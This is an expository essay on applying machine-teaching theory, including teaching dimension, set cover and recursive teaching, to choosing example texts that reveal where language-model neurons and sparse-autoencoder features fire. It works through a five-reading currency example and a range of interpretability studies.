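# Machine teaching and the choice of examples that show where a network feature fires

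## Network features and teaching by example

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should conclude. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist teaching students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist cannot transfer the boundaries between these categories directly into the students' minds, so the students have to learn them from the rock samples the geologist chooses.

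People who study neural networks have a similar task. Each internal part of a network responds to some inputs and not to others, and researchers usually learn which by reading a handful of texts that activate it. These texts can show clearly which inputs produce the strongest response but still give the reader a wrong idea of which inputs produce none.

### Features and their activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each one. The obvious unit to study is a neuron, a single position in such a list. To study a neuron, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, note where the neuron's number is high, and look for what those places have in common.

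This often disappoints. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The cause they suspect is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In that picture the list of numbers x at a given token is roughly a sum:

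x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of such lists, and f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on are non-negative numbers that measure how much of each direction is present. A "feature" can be either a single neuron or a direction of this kind. A feature's activation is its value for a given input, and anyone who can run the network can read this value.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network used to find the directions. It turns x into a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the nonzero ones. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) use lists of 768 numbers and an autoencoder with 6,144 features, 8 of which are active at any one token.

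One feature that Bricken and colleagues found is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where the activation is above 5, so the choice of threshold matters. An input on which the activation exceeds the chosen threshold is a firing example, and any other input is a silent example (the theory of teaching calls them positive and negative). Reducing a graded activation to yes or no loses information, though perhaps not much. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that features are silent so much of the time that a predictor could capture most of their variation just by knowing when they are active and guessing the average strength.

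### Learning a feature from a page of texts

Training an autoencoder involves no labels, so the directions come without names, and someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, usually from a page of example texts. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* documents a public website for browsing features. Each feature's page shows its top activations and some statistics, and has a box where visitors can try their own text. The tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built has a similar page, which also shows the strongest firings by default.

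People can learn a good deal about a feature from examples of where it fires. Bricken and colleagues had one of their co-authors score 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths and the output words that each one promotes. The annotator had a confident and consistent hypothesis for the median slice of a feature's activation range, but could not form one for the median neuron.

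But an autoencoder can have millions of features, and nobody will read millions of pages, so language models now do most of this reading. An explainer is a language model that is given the examples and writes a short description of the feature. Paulo and colleagues first run 10 million tokens of web text through the network and record every feature's activation. These inputs and their recorded activations are the pool. For each feature, they then pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens from the pool in which the feature fires, mark the tokens on which it fires, note the strengths, and prompt the explainer to describe what the excerpts have in common. They put the cost at $200 per million features. The pool provides no examples for features that never fire in it, which for one autoencoder with 131,000 features were about 15% of the features in a layer.

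EleutherAI, the research group behind this procedure, gives a sample of what an explainer sees: three excerpts in which the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The feature may fire on idioms, as most readers will say, but the excerpts fit "informal English phrases of three words or more" equally well. Each of these candidate rules for when the feature fires is a reading (a hypothesis or concept in the theory), and a page of examples nearly always fits several readings.

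A description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad, because it covers every text where the feature fires but also many where it is silent. One that allows "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow, because it misses "stop" after "won't". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any description as a hypothesis about the feature. They consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on selected firing examples, and call for tests on counterexamples and on silent texts that are hard to tell from firing ones.

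### Random draws, questions and teaching

How many examples a learner needs depends heavily on where the examples come from. Zhu and colleagues show this with a simple problem in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, labeled positive if it is at or above a threshold θ and negative if it is below. The learner knows that the rule has this form but does not know θ, and must estimate it to within some error ε.

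If n examples are drawn at random, neighbouring points lie about 1/n apart, and the learner can tell only that θ lies in the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive. Narrowing that gap to ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

A learner that can ask questions does far better. It asks for the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval, discards the half that cannot contain θ, and repeats. The error after n questions shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ, so about log₂(1/ε) questions are enough to reach error ε.

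A teacher who knows the threshold θ needs two examples, one negative and one positive, placed no more than ε apart with θ between them. For an error ε of 0.001, a learner needs roughly 1,000 examples if they are drawn at random and roughly 10 if it chooses which points to ask about. The teacher still needs two, however small the error has to be.

The saving depends on what the learner already knows. Two labelled points locate a threshold only if the learner has ruled out every other kind of rule. If the learner also considered bands, such as a rule that is positive from 0.3 to 0.4 and negative elsewhere, the same two points would not determine the upper edge.

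Drawing examples at random is almost useless for network features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature fires in less than 0.01% of the contexts relevant to it, so a reader would on average need more than 10,000 random excerpts to find one where the feature fires. Every practical method therefore starts by selecting firing texts from the pool.

Asking questions is feasible because the network will process any text. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model starts from the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly, proposes four readings of the feature, and writes new texts to test them, measuring the activation each time. Neuronpedia described one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". The system found zero activation on "won't" and "don't", and narrowed the reading to "can't". However, a language has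 no midpoint, so nothing guarantees that each question will halve the remaining possibilities, and the language model here mainly tests readings it has already proposed.

That leaves teaching. At first sight a teacher is missing, because nobody has the feature's rule in words; if somebody did, they could simply write it down. Zhu and colleagues allow for this case. A teacher may have full information about how the target behaves without any compact statement of it, and can still choose good examples. For a feature this information comes cheaply, since running the network on an input settles whether the feature fires there. The network supplies every label, and the teacher's only problem is which inputs to show. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, slightly adapted, the teacher looks for a set of examples D that minimises

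Risk(R) + η·Cost(D),

where R is the reading that the reader takes away from D, Risk(R) is how far that reading is from the feature's real behaviour, Cost(D) is the burden of going through the examples (often just their number), and η sets how much brevity is worth. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish a teacher who may construct any input from one who must choose from a pool of real items. They note that constructed items can look like nonsense to a human student, which is a reason to prefer real texts for human readers.

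The activation that labels an example depends on the whole input, but a page usually shows only a snippet of it. When Kerrigan and colleagues tried their tool on five doctoral students, they noted that a snippet copied into the test box may produce different activations from those on the page, because words outside the snippet influenced the original ones. A label can therefore mislead readers unless they see enough of the text to account for it.

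### One feature, five readings

For example, suppose a feature fires on units of currency and the pool holds only five snippets. The reader has five possible readings of the feature in mind, R1 to R5, and R2 is the true one.

| Snippet | R1: only the word "dollars" | R2: currency units (true) | R3: any unit after a number | R4: money and finance | R5: quantities or finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
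| A "twenty dollars" | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| B "forty yen" | silent | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| C "six kilograms" | silent | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| D "the bank closed" | silent | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| E "the cat slept" | silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |

The R2 column gives the network's own labels. A teacher who shows a snippet with its label rules out every reading with a different entry in that snippet's row.

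All five readings fit snippets A and E, so each of those rows has the same entry in every column. A reader who has seen only "twenty dollars" (fires) and "the cat slept" (silent) has no evidence favouring R2 over the other four readings, and can choose among them only from prior expectations. Snippets B, C and D do help distinguish the readings. The feature fires on B, which shows that the rule extends beyond dollars. C and D are close silent examples, meaning inputs on which the feature is silent although they resemble inputs on which it fires. C has a number and a unit, and D has to do with money. The theory uses a quantity called the teaching dimension to describe how few snippets would rule out every reading except R2.

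Yet current practice provides many texts like A and E. If this feature fired hardest on dollar amounts, its ten strongest texts would all be variations on A. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* explainer setting works from a feature's strongest texts, with 24 tokens around each peak. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples more widely. It takes the ten strongest texts and adds five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero activations, which would give B a better chance of appearing. Paulo and colleagues recommend something similar because they found that descriptions based only on the strongest texts miss part of what a feature does.

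Silent texts often go to a judge instead of the explainer. The judge is a second language model that receives only the finished description and has to tell firing texts from silent ones. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, run this test with the strongest firing texts and random silent texts. A feature is silent on almost everything, so a random silent text will nearly always resemble E. A judge working from "quantities or finance" (R5) would sort these texts as accurately as one working from the true rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a harder test, using silent texts on which a feature with a similar direction fires. These are more likely to resemble C or D.

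## Deciding exactly what the examples should teach

In the currency table, each snippet was labeled "fires" or "silent". A real network returns a number for every token, so the teacher needs a rule for turning those numbers into a label. Two teachers can use different rules for the same feature without either being wrong, and a text that counts as firing under one rule may count as silent under the other. Teachers should therefore decide on the rule before choosing any examples.

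### Where firing begins

The simplest rule, which Paulo and colleagues use, counts any activation above zero as firing. This makes sense for a sparse autoencoder, because a feature with zero activation adds nothing to the reconstruction. But many neurons have small nonzero values on nearly every token, so a threshold of zero does little to distinguish one token from another.

Even in an autoencoder, a zero can depend on more than how well the text matches the feature. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) distinguish standard autoencoders, in which whether a feature fires does not depend on the other features, from Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. In a Top-K autoencoder, a feature with a positive score can be set to zero because k others scored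 higher. Two texts may therefore match a feature equally well and still get different labels, and a reader cannot tell why from the texts.

A threshold of zero also includes weak firings, which can follow a looser pattern. Only a quarter of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic-script feature were Arabic. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer saw a feature's strongest texts and concluded that the feature was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When it saw texts from across the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy. This raised the description's detection score, which measures how well a judge can tell texts where the feature fires from texts where it doesn't, from 0.74 to 0.93. The second description is better for a reader who wants to know about every firing, but the first may be enough for one who cares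 only about strong firings.

A teacher with that narrower interest can set the threshold at a quantile. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that uses only texts in the top 1% of a feature's activations, and applies it to both neurons and autoencoder features. A quantile means the same thing for features with very different scales, but the threshold it sets changes whenever the pool of texts changes. It can also mislead readers, because a text at the 98th percentile may show exactly the same pattern as one at the 99th, and a reader who sees it labelled "silent" will look for a difference that isn't there.

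The remaining option is to teach several bands of activation separately, say strong, weak and silent. This would suit the Arabic feature, but it would take more examples, and the reader would have to learn two boundaries. Nobody seems to have tested it as a way of teaching features. The nearest evidence is that the median detection score rose only from 0.73 to 0.74 when Paulo and colleagues printed activation strengths beside the examples.

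### Tokens, passages and context

A feature has an activation at each token, but readers usually see whole passages, so the teacher also needs a rule for labelling a passage. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use the highest activation at any token, reasoning that a feature may reasonably respond to a single word. The PRISM method ranks passages by their mean activation. A long passage with one sharp peak ranks high by maximum activation but low by mean activation.

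Examples can teach which passages a feature fires on or which tokens, and the better choice depends on the kind of feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on verbs such as "is" in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax". The explainer described them as verbs that link a subject to additional information. With this description, a judge who had to say whether the correct tokens were marked in a passage scored 0.9. A judge who had to pick out the passages where the feature fires scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every passage contains such a verb, so the description is little help in telling which passages the feature fires on. For a feature that follows the topic of a text, labels on whole passages should be good enough.

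Scores based on passage labels are also steadier. van der Ben and colleagues reworded descriptions without changing their meaning and measured how much of the variation in scores still came from lasting differences between features. The share was 82% in one model and 93% in the other for judgements of passages, but only 24% and 27% for judgements of marked tokens. A sensible compromise is to label the passage and mark the tokens inside it, as Paulo and colleagues do for their explainer.

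It is hard to decide how much of a passage to show, because a feature may stop firing when the passage is shortened. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut texts on which features fired down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side, then ran the shortened texts through the network. Many features no longer fired. They kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their own shortened texts, which excluded 51% of the features sampled from autoencoders with 65,000 features and 79% of those from autoencoders with a million.

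Paulo and colleagues, however, found that excerpt length did not significantly affect their scores. The two results are compatible because descriptions can be good on average and still miss features that depend on distant words, as Paulo and colleagues expect to happen with 32-token excerpts. A teacher can guard against this by running each excerpt through the model on its own and keeping it only if its label still holds. In the usual kind of language model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so only trimming the beginning of an excerpt can change the activations of the tokens that remain.

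### The pool, and an illusion about BERT

The pool of texts that examples are drawn from matters because readers take whatever those texts have in common to be part of the rule. The best-known warning is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which found that a neuron's activations in BERT, an early language model from Google, can seem to stand for one simple concept when they reflect something much more complicated. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons.

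The examples that activated one direction most strongly suggested different concepts in different datasets. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a single simple concept and no sign that another dataset suggested a different one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. The first is that common text datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. The second is the geometry of BERT's internal space. If sentences close together there resemble one another, the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will share something. The researchers therefore advise testing any interpretation on more than one dataset.

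BERT's neurons differ from sparse-autoencoder features, and the later evidence is mixed. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that fires when the model is about to produce a number or date that is probably made up. The pattern first appeared in question-answering and summarising tasks, and it held in a far more varied corpus that included clinical dialogues and statements in German. However, this is only one feature, and it had already proved useful.

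Averages over many features can hide large changes in individual scores. When Paulo and colleagues switched from one web corpus to the Pile, a broad mixture of texts, the median detection score barely moved, from 0.74 to 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues compared four corpora on one model and found mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688, but the scores of individual features shifted a lot. They shifted even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so specialised features are an unlikely explanation. Drawing a fresh sample from the same corpus also reshuffled the scores, so some of the apparent disagreement between corpora may be sampling noise, and it doesn't show that the features meant different things in each corpus.

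A narrow pool can also make a feature seem never to fire. For one autoencoder, Paulo and colleagues found that the share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 1% with the switch to the Pile. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and wrote prompts from the words that each feature makes the model more likely to produce. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running representation that every layer adds to, but only 9% of those from inside the layers. In most successful cases, a start marker and one more token were enough.

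A broad pool is better when choosing examples because the reader should learn a rule that holds in general. A narrow pool makes sense if the reader only wants to know what the feature does on, for instance, medical records. The teacher should then say that the interpretation of the feature applies to medical records.

### Too wide or too narrow

If a reader is going to end up slightly wrong, the teacher should know which way would do less harm. The Risk(R) of the earlier formula can be split in two:

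Risk(R) = a·P(R predicts firing, feature silent) + b·P(R predicts silence, feature fires)

Here a is the penalty for a reading that is too wide, b is the penalty for one that is too narrow, and P is the share of texts on which each error occurs.

That share depends heavily on the mixture of texts. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, and a reading covers all of those plus 1% of the rest. In a million ordinary passages, the reading picks out the 100 that fire and 9,999 that do not, or about a hundred wrong passages for each right one. In a test with 100 firing and 100 silent passages, the mixture Paulo and colleagues use, the same reading makes about one mistake in 200, so wide readings look nearly harmless. Counting errors in ordinary text is no better a guide, because the reading "this feature never fires" would be wrong on only one passage in 10,000.

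Whether it is worse for a description of the feature to be too wide or too narrow depends on what the reader will do next. Someone who uses it to search for texts will get too many false hits if it is too wide. Someone who plans to switch the feature off needs to know every kind of text this will affect, so a description that is too narrow is worse.

Current methods describe some features too narrowly and others too broadly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds that descriptions written from the texts that activate a feature most strongly mostly reflect one language or a few, and miss weaker firings in others. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a description that was too broad. Neuronpedia described a feature as instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature fired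 on code in the Dart programming language.

### When similar texts do not fire

In the Dart case, a better description of the feature existed. In other cases, the feature itself may fire on some texts but not on similar ones. To measure how often this happens, Tian and colleagues define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those known to activate it.

For each feature, they gathered 15 excerpts on which it fires, ten of the strongest and five drawn from the rest with a preference for higher activations. They gave these to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts with the same traits and the same amount of variety. They left out any description of the feature because a bad description could cause a failure to fire, and early trials with descriptions had produced fewer firings. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new texts on which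 it fires.

Most features did well, with an average of 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. But of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers showed people some that had failed to make the feature fire, mixed with real texts that did and with texts written for other features. The judges did not know which was which. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real texts that made it fire.

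A few of the failures still seem to result from the method. Eight features with high interpretability scores never fired on any new text. For three of them, the cause may be that the new texts began with the crucial words and so gave the feature no context. The averages also leave out rare features and the many features that failed on their own shortened texts, so they describe an autoencoder's easier features.

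Low sensitivity is a different problem from badly chosen examples. If people cannot tell the silent texts from the firing ones, the boundary may follow no rule that a reader could state, and adding close silent examples will produce a list of exceptions. Sometimes there is a rule, but it involves a second feature. In feature absorption, for example, a mathematics feature stays silent on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires there, and training rewards the autoencoder for using one feature instead of two. Once somebody notices the algebra feature, the examples can teach "mathematics except algebra." If nobody finds such an explanation, the examples should teach only that the feature fires on about half the texts of this kind.

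### When examples of inputs are not enough

Some features have several unrelated senses. The PRISM method looks for these senses by taking 1,000 texts from the top 1% of activations, sorting the texts into five clusters by similarity, and having a language model describe the 20 texts with the strongest activations in each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL had been labeled "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to have one sense. The clusters suggested at least three: quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

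The method produces five clusters for every feature, so not every cluster is a real sense. On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 at separating texts written to fit it from control texts, where 0.5 is chance, but the average over all five was 0.65. Even so, Han and colleagues found that writing a single description in one pass fails for features with several patterns, so their system considers several readings.

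When a feature has several senses and its example texts are mixed together, readers tend to look for one thing all the texts share, and they will probably settle on something vague or wrong. They need either to be told that they are looking for a list of rules or to see the examples in groups. More examples are also needed, because each sense requires its own.

Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. The description based on its inputs had a detection score of 0.6.

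*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firing tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures how much more likely the promoted tokens become when researchers turn the feature up. One feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. In two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, and few features scored high on both. A feature with a low input score may still fire on a consistent pattern. For example, a feature that fired only on currency names and promoted only numbers would have an input score of zero, but examples could still teach people where it fires.

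Describing the texts a feature fires on and describing the words it promotes often give complementary information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They compared the two descriptions for 100 features where both had passed their tests. In 41% the descriptions were similar, in 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the description of the promoted words was a more general version of the description of the firing texts, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Explainers that received both the firing texts and the promoted words generally did better than those that received only one.

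So for a feature in a late layer, it is worth printing the promoted words beside the examples. These words don't fully describe the feature either. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the effect of turning a feature up can vary with the input, and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

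## The smallest set that rules out every other reading

Once the teacher has a rule for labelling texts, the next question is how many labelled texts the reader needs. Computer scientists answered this around 1990 for an idealised reader who starts with a fixed list of possible readings and uses the examples only to cross out readings they contradict. Nobody seems to have worked out the number for a real network feature, and it would depend on which readings were on the list. The theory still shows which examples are worth including and which kinds of rule take many examples to teach.

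### Teaching sets and teaching dimension

A teaching set for a reading is a set of labelled examples that this reading fits and no other reading on the list fits. The teaching dimension of a reading is the size of its smallest teaching set. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a whole list L by its hardest member:

TD(L) = max over readings R in L of ( min over teaching sets S for R of |S| )

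Here |S| is the number of examples in S. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, by Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, gives equal credit for the definition to Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano, who developed the idea independently.

In the currency example, the true reading is R2 (currency units), and the teacher has to rule out four others. Only "forty yen" rules out R1 (only the word "dollars"), only "six kilograms" rules out R3 (any unit after a number), and only "the bank closed" rules out R4 (money and finance), so any teaching set for R2 must include all three. These three are enough, because either of the last two also rules out R5 (quantities or finance). The smallest teaching set for R2 is therefore "forty yen" (fires), "six kilograms" (silent) and "the bank closed" (silent).

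The other readings need fewer examples than R2, which has one narrower alternative and three wider ones to rule out. R1 needs only "forty yen" labelled silent, because the feature would fire there under the other four readings. R3, R4 and R5 each need "six kilograms" and "the bank closed", with a different pair of labels for each reading. R1 to R5 therefore need 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2 examples respectively, and the teaching dimension of the list is 3.

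*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) shows the same effect with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Most thresholds need one example on each side, but to teach that every number is positive, the teacher only needs to show that 1 is, because no lower threshold is possible. If the threshold could be any real number, no finite set of examples would be enough, since infinitely many thresholds would fit between the two closest examples. That is why the earlier threshold problem asked only for an estimate within ε.

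Goldman and Kearns conclude that the teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of labels a reader must ask for to identify the hardest reading on a list. Once the reader is certain of a reading, the labeled examples rule out every other one, so they form a teaching set.

### Finding the smallest set

For each example, the teacher can write down which rivals of the true reading it rules out. For R2 the result is:

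| Snippet and label | Rivals ruled out |
|---|---|
| A "twenty dollars", fires | none |
| B "forty yen", fires | R1 |
| C "six kilograms", silent | R3, R5 |
| D "the bank closed", silent | R4, R5 |
| E "the cat slept", silent | none |

The teacher wants the fewest rows that together contain every rival. This is the set-cover problem of picking as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every object. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to finding a smallest set cover.

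Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Goldman and Kearns show that teaching stays hard even when each input is positive under at most three readings.

The smallest set is easy to find when there are few rival readings. With four rivals, an example can rule out one of only 16 combinations, counting the one that contains no rivals. Even a pool of a million texts therefore contains at most 16 kinds of example, and a computer can try every selection of them. With 40 rivals there are about a trillion combinations, and exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

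The usual alternative is the greedy method. The teacher picks the example that rules out the most rivals, then the one that rules out the most of those remaining, and continues until no rivals are left. For R2, the teacher could start with C, which rules out R3 and R5, then use D to rule out R4 and B to rule out R1. Three examples is the fewest possible.

The greedy method can also pick more examples than necessary. Suppose the rivals are numbered 1 to 6. One example rules out 1, 2 and 3, another rules out 4, 5 and 6, and a third rules out 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy teacher takes the third example first because it rules out the most rivals. It then needs both of the others to rule out 3 and 6, so it uses three examples when the first two would have been enough.

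Václav Chvátal proved that with m rivals, the greedy set is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest one. For 100 rivals, that limit is a factor of about 5.6. The greedy set is often much closer to the minimum size.

### Rules that take few examples and rules that take many

Suppose a feature fires on the years from 1914 to 1918, and the reader knows the rule is an unbroken range of years. The teacher needs four examples, two where the feature fires (1914 and 1918) and two where it doesn't (1913 and 1919). The reader could think the range was shorter if either of the first two were missing, or that it went on for another year in that direction if either of the last two were.

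Goldman and Kearns prove the general version of this for boxes, which are rules that require each of d numerical properties to lie within its own range. The teacher shows one firing example with every property at its lowest allowed value and another with every property at its highest. Any box that contains both must contain the whole true box. The teacher then needs a silent example just beyond each of the 2d limits, because no single example can rule out an extension in two different directions. The total is 2 + 2d examples. For ten properties, that is 22, of which 20 are silent.

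Close silent examples are just as important for rules that combine several conditions. Suppose a text has n yes-or-no properties and the feature fires only when r of them have particular values. The teacher starts with two firing examples that agree on the r required properties and differ on all the others, which shows that the others are irrelevant. Next come r silent examples, each of which matches the first firing example except that it breaks one condition. This makes r + 2 examples, however many irrelevant properties there are. (If every property is required, n + 1 are enough.)

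For example, the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has roughly two conditions: the word must be "stop" and must come just after a negative contraction. Four examples could teach this. The feature fires on "don't stop" and "won't stop", in two texts that otherwise share as little as possible, and does not fire on "please stop" or "don't go". However, the proof assumes that the teacher can find an input with any combination of properties. Real texts rarely differ in exactly one respect, so a pool of them may not contain such a small teaching set.

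Other rules take far more examples to teach. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe a list of readings for a domain of m items. One reading is that no item is positive, and each of the others is that a particular item is the only positive one. A single positive example teaches any of the one-item readings. But a negative example rules out only one of them, so the teacher has to show all m items to teach that nothing is positive.

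This applies to features that seem never to fire. No matter how many texts a reader sees where the feature doesn't fire, it could still fire on one that was left out. This is a realistic worry, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated many features that were listed as never firing.

Exceptions cause the same problem. If the reader thinks the feature may fire on every currency except one, but doesn't know which, the teacher must show a firing example for every currency to rule out an exception. Goldman and Kearns point out that this is the worst case, because a list of N readings never needs more than N − 1 examples and this list needs exactly that many. If the reader stops considering the hard reading, "every currency", a single example is enough for each of the others. For a hard reading, they suggest first teaching a similar but easier one, then listing the inputs on which the two differ.

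A feature with several senses falls between these extremes. Suppose it has k senses, and the reader thinks any one of them might not be part of the rule. A reading that leaves out one sense differs from the truth only on texts where the feature fires because of that sense alone. The teacher must therefore show at least one such text for each sense, or k firing examples in all. A text that contains two of the senses doesn't help, because the feature would fire on it even if the rule left one of them out.

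Goldman and Kearns calculate how many examples are enough when each sense is a set of properties that must all be present. The teacher can teach the senses one after another, using one firing example for each sense and one silent example for each of its required properties. Three senses with two required properties each therefore need at most nine examples.

Their proof needs the reader to know k in advance. Examples can force the reader to add another sense but cannot show that there are no more. The teacher has to state k separately, which other researchers have called giving the learner trusted information. For the GPT-2 XL neuron with three apparent senses, the page would need at least one firing example of each and a note that there are three senses.

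Lists of the same length can take very different numbers of examples to teach from. A list of 1,000 readings can have a teaching dimension of 999, as with the exceptions, or of 1, if every reading has some input on which it alone predicts firing. Some long lists need few examples because their readings overlap in a regular way. Suppose that for any two readings, the list also contains the one that predicts firing exactly where those two disagree. Then every example that rules out anything rules out at least half of the remaining rivals, so ten examples are enough for 1,000 readings.

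### What firing examples can teach on their own

A firing example rules out only readings that predict silence there. It therefore cannot rule out a reading wider than the true one, meaning one that covers everything the true reading covers and more. R3, R4 and R5 are all wider than R2, so a page that shows only firing examples of currency cannot rule out any of them, even with a thousand texts. Likewise, silent examples alone cannot rule out narrower readings such as R1.

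Beros, Gao and Zilles (2016), in *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models*, call the number of examples needed in this situation the positive teaching dimension, and set it to infinity when no collection of positive examples is enough. On the currency list it is infinite for every reading except R5, the widest, which needs two firing examples, "six kilograms" and "the bank closed".

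This is a serious objection to pages that show only firing texts, but it assumes that the reader has no preference among the readings that remain. If the reader always picks the narrowest reading that fits, firing examples can teach all five readings. "Twenty dollars" teaches R1. "Forty yen" teaches R2, because R1 does not fit it and R2 is narrower than the other three. "Six kilograms" teaches R3, "the bank closed" teaches R4, and those last two texts together teach R5.

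*Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) shows that this approach works for any finite list in which the overlap of any two readings is also on the list. The currency list has this property, since R3 and R4 overlap on exactly the snippets that R2 covers. Boxes also have it if the list includes an empty box. A reader who picks the smallest box containing the firing examples needs only two examples, at opposite corners of the box, so with ten properties the reader needs 2 examples instead of 22.

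So whether a page of firing texts can teach where a feature stops depends on how the reader chooses among the readings that fit. Explainers don't seem to choose the narrowest one reliably. The description of the Dart feature, for instance, was much too broad. A prompt could ask for the narrowest description that fits, but the explainer would then leave out whatever the examples didn't cover, so it would be more important to show firing examples from the feature's whole range.

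### Shared conventions

Teaching takes fewer examples when the teacher and the reader share a convention, such as preferring the narrowest reading. Recursive teaching uses a different convention, which comes from the list of readings itself. The teacher finds the readings with the smallest teaching sets, removes them from the list, and works out the teaching sets again for the readings that remain, repeating this until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any stage.

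On the currency list, R1 is removed first because it needs only one example. The other four readings then need only "six kilograms" and "the bank closed", since each gives the two snippets a different combination of labels. The teaching dimension falls from 3 to 2. If both snippets are labelled silent, R1 and R2 fit equally well, but a reader who knows the convention will choose R2, because a teacher of R1 would have shown "forty yen" instead.

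The saving can be larger. In *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme*, Mansouri and Zilles (2022) work through a list of 13 readings of five items. The hardest reading ordinarily needs all five items, but recursive teaching never needs more than three. For a list made up of "nothing is positive" and the one-item readings, the number of examples needed for the hardest reading falls from m, the number of items, to 1. The teacher first sets aside the one-item readings, using one positive example for each. The only reading left is that the feature never fires, which the teacher can convey by showing no examples.

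Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, describes recursive teaching in terms of preferences. The reader ranks the readings by preference and chooses the most preferred one that fits the examples, so the examples only have to rule out readings that the reader doesn't rank lower than the intended one. When the list of readings is finite, the best ranking requires the same number of examples as the recursive procedure.

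The teacher and the reader must use the same order, though. Suppose a teacher following the recursive convention teaches R2 by showing two examples where the feature doesn't fire, "six kilograms" and "the bank closed". A reader who prefers the narrowest reading will conclude that the feature fires only on "dollars".

If the teacher and the reader can agree on conventions, they could also agree on a code. They could number the snippets and the readings, and let each snippet stand for the reading with the same number. One example would then always be enough, but it would teach the reader nothing about the feature. Researchers call this collusion. The original definition of a teaching set prevents it by requiring that only the right reading fit the examples.

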